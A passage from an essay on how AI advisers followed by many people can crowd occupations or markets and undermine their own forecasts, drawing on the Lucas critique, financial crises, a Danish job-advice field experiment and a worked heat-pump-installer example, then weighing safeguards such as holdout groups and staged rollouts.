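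Employers can lose too. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than the separate judgements it replaces. If one employer's tool misses a good candidate, a rival with a different method may still hire that person, but a rival with the same tool will not. The proof does not establish how often shared algorithms make decisions worse.

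### Advice that changes what it predicts

Both market simulations take the true value of the assets as given. Ross and colleagues set it at 100, 120 and 90, and Kohli takes it from past returns. AI traders can move prices away from these values but cannot change the values themselves. The simulations therefore show herding and its effect on prices, but leave out cases in which an adviser changes the company, bank or household it is assessing.

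Suppose advisers wrongly value a company at $90 a share when it is worth $100, and their users sell until the price is $90. In either simulation, the company would still be worth $100, and anyone who bought at $90 would get a bargain. But a real company might have planned to issue new shares to pay for a factory. If it cancels the factory because of the low price and is then worth only $94 a share, the advisers' error has shrunk from $10 to $4 because people acted on it. The advisers' record will look better, and a model retrained on the company's results will rate the company as weak.

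Fu and colleagues' bank comes closer to this, since withdrawals force it to sell assets at a discount and can make it insolvent even if it was sound. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models a market in which AI predictions partly determine the values they forecast. As more traders in the model adopt AI, large trades move prices more.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* also proposes a way to detect shared AI errors in real data. If institutions that use AI receive similar signals, their returns should be about as alike in calm markets as in a crisis, because the institutions make the same errors in both. If borrowing and forced sales are what make their returns similar, the returns should become more alike when markets are under stress. To run the test, regulators would need to know which institutions use AI to trade.

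## Which lessons carry over to AI advisers

The precedents suggest that an AI adviser could do harm even while sincerely trying to help. The argument has four premises:

1. Many people act on the advice.
2. Their actions change the relationships the adviser relies on.
3. The adviser does not foresee the change.
4. Nobody corrects the advice before it does serious harm.

If all four premises hold at once in the same field, an honest adviser with a good record can do widespread harm. The argument does not show that this is likely. A route planner may meet the first two premises and still do little damage, because any traffic jam it causes is visible within minutes. The premises therefore need to be tested separately in each field.

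### How many people follow AI advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of this group said they had followed its advice. The figure was 64.8% among those who had discussed careers. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial suggestions, and giving the model personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

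People's reports of following the chatbot's advice probably overstate its influence. In a control group that chatted about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice. Some people may have been reporting things they would have done anyway.

Official records show a much smaller effect in a Danish experiment. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, studied 92,098 unemployed people who had to visit a government website every week, where some of them saw suggestions for other occupations. In the first four weeks, people shown suggestions sent 27.1% of their applications to occupations the system would suggest for them, compared with 26.5% in the control group. A conversation may persuade people better than a box on a website, but the difference is a reason not to treat survey answers as an adoption share.

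People also judge the advice they get. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system gave bad reasons for it. This protects people only from badly argued advice, and a recommendation can have excellent reasons behind it and be sound for one person, yet cause harm when thousands follow it.

An adviser can also change people's plans without recommending anything. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a trial in which people reflected on their careers by either talking to a GPT-4o agent or writing in a journal. Those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. Seith (2026) reports in *How AI is influencing students’ university decisions* that AI has influenced nearly a quarter of international school students' decisions about university.

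### Career advice that fills the occupation it recommends

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 600 openings a year for heat-pump installers. Each year 500 people start the two-year course, and all of them find work afterwards. Based on this record, an AI adviser recommends the course to 1,000 users who like practical work. If 65% follow the advice, 1,150 people start the course, and two years later only 52% of them find work as installers.

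The developer retrains the adviser every January on the latest results, but nobody who followed the advice looks for a job until the third year. The adviser therefore recommends the course three years in a row. Once the bad results arrive, it advises people against the course, and we assume the number who start it falls to 200. The table assumes that installers who don't find work at once leave the occupation.

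| Year of starting the course | Latest success rate in the adviser's data | Starters each year | Starters who find work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100% | 1,150 | 52% |
| 4 to 6 | 52% | 200 | 100% |
| 7 to 9 | 100% | 1,150 | 52% |

Over the first six years, 1,650 people train for jobs that don't exist, and then employers fail to fill 1,200 openings. Only 2,400 people become installers, compared with 3,000 if the adviser had given no advice, even though the success rates in its data were correct every time. In a real labour market, wages would adjust and some trainees would wait for a job, so the swings would probably be smaller.

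The Danish experiment provides evidence of such crowding. Its recommendations came from a reduced-form relationship in past data on which occupations unemployed people had moved into. Altmann and colleagues also varied the share of job seekers who received advice, from none in ten municipalities to 60% in 44 and 90% in the other 44. Those who received advice saw recommended occupations, the number of vacancies in the occupations they had already chosen, or both.

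In areas where fewer than half of job seekers received advice, either kind of information raised the hours and earnings of those who saw it by 8.5 to 9.5% over the next year. Those who saw it did no better than the control group in areas where more than three-quarters received advice. Data on job applications suggest this was because they were applying for occupations in which they faced more competition from one another.

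Altmann and colleagues also fitted a straight line to these effects. For people who saw recommended occupations, the table shows the gain in yearly earnings estimated from that line, in Danish kroner, compared with an area where nobody receives advice. Average earnings were about 146,000 kroner.

| Share receiving advice | Gain for people with advice | Gain for people without it | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
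| 25% | 13,800 | 2,000 | 4,900 |
| 50% | 9,300 | 4,000 | 6,600 |
| 75% | 4,700 | 5,900 | 5,000 |
| 100% | 100 | – | 100 |

On these figures, advice achieves the most when half of people receive it and almost nothing when everyone does. People without advice gain because the others move to different occupations, though this estimate is uncertain. The straight line is also only an approximation. When Altmann and colleagues grouped areas by the share of people receiving advice, the gain for those with advice was only about 1,000 kroner where that share exceeded 75%.

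This is the best field evidence for the second premise, and it is based on real earnings rather than a simulation. As a precedent for AI advisers, it has two weaknesses. First, the recommendations changed earnings surprisingly much given how little they changed applications. Second, when a high share of job seekers received the advice, it became useless rather than harmful. The heat-pump trainees lose two years if they train for the wrong job, whereas a job seeker who applies for the wrong job loses an afternoon.

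### Advice that differs only on the surface

A defender of AI advisers might argue that a chatbot that knows a person's skills, debts and family can tailor its advice to that person instead of telling everyone the same thing. If the adviser in the example spread its 1,000 users evenly over ten occupations with 100 spare openings each, no occupation would have more users than openings.

The Danish advice was tailored too. Job seekers listed the occupations they wanted from about 1,020 options, and the system suggested up to three alternatives. But people with similar profiles, who were the most likely to compete for the same jobs, got similar suggestions. Altmann and colleagues think this problem is probably fundamental to tailored job advice.

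Varying the wording or the reasons does not reduce crowding if the recommended action stays the same. A chatbot could tell one user that heat pump work suits her interest in the climate and another that it suits his need for a steady income, and both would enrol on the same course. To find out how varied the advice is, a provider would have to count the actions the chatbot recommends.

Using several providers may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the comparison of more than 350 models mentioned earlier, found that models tend to err in the same way. It then simulated job markets in which employers used the same model, models from one company, or models picked at random, to test how this similarity affects hiring.

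### Why retraining is not enough

A common answer to the third and fourth premises is to keep the model up to date. *Taking AI Out of the Vacuum*, Etchepare's student essay on AI in finance, counts continuous recalibration as part of what makes a model reliable. An AI adviser can also search the web and read yesterday's vacancies, which no economist could do in 1970.

Live data would help an adviser with many breaks. If a factory closes, the adviser can stop recommending jobs there the same day. Live data would also have helped in the heat-pump example, because course enrolments show the crowding two years before the job results do.

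But as with the Phillips curve, a model can track current conditions well and still give bad advice about what a new policy would do. Before the adviser's first recommendation, the latest data show every installer finding work, but they include no year in which 1,150 people started the course. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), which uses GPT-3.5 to estimate how online loans would have turned out at other interest rates, likewise treats predicting observed outcomes well as necessary but not sufficient for answering such questions.

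### Can an AI system predict how people will respond?

Unlike the models Lucas criticised, language models can reason about how people respond to incentives, much as an economist does with a structural model. When a user asks what would happen if everyone took up the same trade, a chatbot can explain that the trade would become overcrowded.

In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, Fernández-Villaverde (2020) argued that machine learning is subject to the Lucas critique because it produces reduced-form statistical models. He allowed partial exceptions where researchers have experimental data or use machine learning to help estimate a structural model. He was writing before chatbots, and researchers have since tested whether language models can predict how people will respond to things they have not yet experienced.

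Language models have predicted the results of survey experiments well. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 simulated Americans' answers in 70 experiments with 469 measured effects. Its predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people, and they stayed accurate for studies that were not public when its training data ended. However, it systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

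Training models on past experiments also improves their predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for completely new studies were 36% closer to the real distribution of answers.

Language models predict what people say better than what they do. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested three language models against data on 59,508 people in 62 countries, who had seen either one of 11 messages about climate change or none. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regressions fitted to the data. But their estimates of how much a message changed those answers were off by about 9 percentage points, twice the regressions' error. The errors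 were largest for what people did. People's beliefs about the climate were only weakly correlated with their actions (0.11), while in the models' simulations the correlation was 0.39.

Li and Ji also chose a prompt that made the simulated individuals more realistic, but it made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine cases. A developer who checks only whether simulated users look like real ones could therefore get a worse forecast of how real users will react. The three models were small and already old in 2026, so newer ones may do better, but checking whether simulated users look realistic would still be a different test from checking whether they predict real users' reactions.

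*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested four models on the results of 40 published evaluations of real policies. GPT-5.2 was right 96.3% of the time and the other three between 68% and 80%. All the cases were well known enough to be in the training data, so the test does not show how the models would do on a new policy. The models still often failed on surprising results. When day-care centres started fining parents for picking up their children late, more parents came late, and the models got this right only 39% of the time. A prompt that falsely claimed analysts had found no effect lowered overall accuracy from 81% to 57%.

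*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test of new policies. It used five rule changes on the Chinese social network Weibo, which lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. One change introduced payments for approved corrections. Models received the rules and earlier data, and had to predict whether four measures of activity would rise, fall or stay about the same. GPT-6 Astra was right 66.7% of the time, while 12 human forecasters averaged 50% and the other three models scored between 39% and 53%.

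The same models were much worse at predicting how events would unfold. When Fan and colleagues used them to set up day-by-day simulations, the correlation between simulated and actual activity ranged from −0.10 to 0.16. Five rule changes are also a small sample, although they yield 40 questions.

In a simulated economy, researchers can change the policy regime at will. In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, arpitrage and Imas trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on data from a standard DSGE model and tested it on settings that were not in its training data. It usually predicted the direction of a shock's effect correctly and its size roughly, but its forecasts swung back and forth too much. Regressions of the kind Lucas criticised had squared errors about ten times as large.

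The transformer received the economy's parameters and shocks, which real forecasters do not have. In a later test without them, it still beat a standard statistical method. arpitrage and Imas conclude that AI weakens the Lucas critique in practice, at least for policies close to those in the training data, but does not abolish it.

In a reply in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, whymacro distinguishes networks given the conditions an economy must satisfy from networks given only the data. *Neural Attention in Heterogeneous-Agent Economies* (2026) combines the two approaches by having a transformer forecast how the economy will develop while households in the model still work out their own best decisions.

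These tests make the third premise less secure than it was for the models of the 1960s. An AI adviser may well predict the direction of people's response. But the heat-pump adviser must also predict its size, because 100 extra trainees would all find work but not all of 650 would. It must also predict how much responses vary from person to person. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) found that language models often reproduced the effects in nine experiments on business decisions but got the spread of people's choices wrong.

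None of these tests asked a model to predict what happens once many people follow its own advice. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) warns that a language model's behaviour on familiar tasks may not carry over to new ones, so success in old experiments is limited evidence. *General Social Agents* (2025) offers a partial solution, in which researchers define a large family of situations in advance, draw some at random and test the model against people's responses to them. The results then support claims about the rest of the family. But to support claims about a world in which half of all school-leavers consult the same adviser, the family would have to include that world, and nobody can yet collect responses from it.

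### A provider that can see its own influence

In August 2007 no quantitative fund knew how many others held its shares. A large AI provider is in a better position because it can count its own recommendations. Suppose there are 100 spare openings for heat pump trainees, and 65% of people usually follow the adviser's recommendation to train. The provider can expect 1,000 recommendations to produce 650 extra trainees, so it could stop after 154. A chatbot in a single conversation cannot do this, however well it reasons, unless the provider tells it what it has recommended in other conversations.

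The provider may still never learn whether a user enrolled, and it doesn't see its competitors' recommendations. If there are 500 candidates for 600 jobs and three providers each send 100 more people to fill the same 100 openings, 800 people will compete for the 600 jobs.

A provider that limits its recommendations also has to choose who gets them. Heat pumps may still look like the best choice for the 155th user, and an adviser that doesn't say so is no longer acting only in that user's interest. Altmann and colleagues suggest concentrating recommendations on those who benefit most. In Denmark, recommendations mainly helped job seekers who had been looking in occupations with poor prospects, while vacancy numbers helped those whose occupations were in demand.

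Fernández-Villaverde's main objection to planning by algorithm also applies to AI advisers. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that the knowledge needed to allocate resources is spread among many people, who often have no incentive to reveal it. Users tell chatbots a great deal, but they might stop being candid if they knew the adviser was rationing good careers. A user who wanted to be an installer would have reason to exaggerate how much he liked practical work.

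The same reach lets the provider steer people, for example towards colleges that pay it. A large adoption share therefore makes the third premise easier to avoid but increases the damage a provider with bad aims could do.

### What is special to finance

The worst financial precedents depended on borrowing and forced sales. An installer who can't find a job doesn't force other installers out of theirs. Overcrowding in a trade discourages newcomers, so it tends to correct itself, though perhaps only after people have wasted several years. Loops like those in finance can still occur elsewhere, for example if an adviser tells people to fill their petrol tanks and others see the empty pumps and rush to do the same.

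In financial markets, prices can reveal a mistake within days, as they did in August 2007. Advice about careers, medicine or schooling usually has no such signal. Errors in these fields may spread more slowly but can last much longer.

Finally, a portfolio insurer sold one strategy in one market, whereas a general-purpose adviser works in many fields. In the heat-pump example, a college with only 600 places would have limited the damage. But the college might ask the same adviser whether to expand, and a bank might ask it whether to lend the college the money. If they all rely on the same mistaken forecast, the usual checks disappear. This concern has no good precedent, and researchers have not yet measured how often such shared reliance occurs.

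| Precedent | Condition that made it fail | Do AI advisers meet it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips curve | People changed their behaviour under a new policy | Often, though newer models can foresee some of the change | Models predict direction better than size (Ashokkumar and colleagues; Fan and colleagues) |
| Portfolio insurance and VaR limits | Falling prices forced many investors to sell | Only if the advice includes automatic sales or users borrow heavily | Simulations, such as Kohli's |
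| Quantitative funds in 2007 | Many funds held the same shares without knowing it, and had borrowed | Crowding yes, borrowing usually no | Danish field experiment |
| Hospital risk scores | Acting on a prediction removed the evidence against it | Yes, if the advice decides who gets treatment, a loan or a job | Mostly theory and invented cases |

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is a holdout group, a random set of people who don't receive the advice. It shows whether the advice helps the people who get it, but it can be badly misleading about crowding. In Denmark, comparing everyone who saw recommendations with everyone who saw no advice showed no significant difference in earnings after a year. The comparison missed both the large gain where few people received advice and the loss of that gain where most did. The table of Danish results shows that when 75% of people receive advice,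 they earn less than their neighbours without it, although both groups earn more than they would if nobody had advice.

To detect crowding, a provider has to withhold advice from whole areas and vary the share of people who receive it in the others, as Altmann and colleagues did in Denmark. This leaves some people without useful advice. In the Danish study, 10,100 people lived in municipalities where nobody received it. Such a test is also harder to run with a chatbot, because people who don't get an answer from one can ask another.

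Expanding a service in stages limits the damage from an unexpected response. But if the Danish government had stopped at 25% and extrapolated, it would have expected a gain of 13,800 kroner per person from a full rollout, which actually yields almost nothing. Each stage also has to last until results arrive, so three trial stages of a two-year course would take at least six years. Tracking enrolments or job applications would be much faster, but would show only that competition is growing, not how it affects people's lives.

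A provider can also track how its forecast errors change as the share of people using similar advisers grows, which helps to show whether its own influence is making the errors worse. This takes little extra work if the provider already records outcomes, but it also needs to know how many people use such advisers, which may require competitors to share data. The method fails when predictions are self-fulfilling, like those of the hospital model whose error fell to zero, so providers also have to track how people fare.

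Publishing the rule behind the advice follows Lucas's recommendation for governments. If an adviser's provider announced that it would never send more people to an occupation than there were spare openings, colleges and employers could plan for that. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) explain in *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* that a fixed rule lets people in an organisation rely on each other's actions. Coordination becomes harder when decisions change with every new prediction, a problem they call the AI bullwhip effect.

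A fixed rule ignores new information, and outsiders can exploit it, as traders did in 1987 when they sold ahead of the portfolio insurers. Because a chatbot's answers depend on how users phrase their questions, its provider can publish limits and priorities but hardly a complete rule. Those limits and priorities help only if outsiders can check that the provider keeps to them when it would rather not.

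Varying the timing of advice reduces the risk that everyone acts at once. Spreading out trades had this effect in Kohli's simulated market. Random timing also makes the effects of advice easier to detect, because people who get it later serve as a comparison group for those who get it first. But some users have to wait, which may matter a great deal if prices are moving or an illness is getting worse. Drivers who leave 20 minutes apart can avoid a jam, but a delay of a few weeks would not help the heat-pump trainees, because they would still be competing for the same 600 openings that year.
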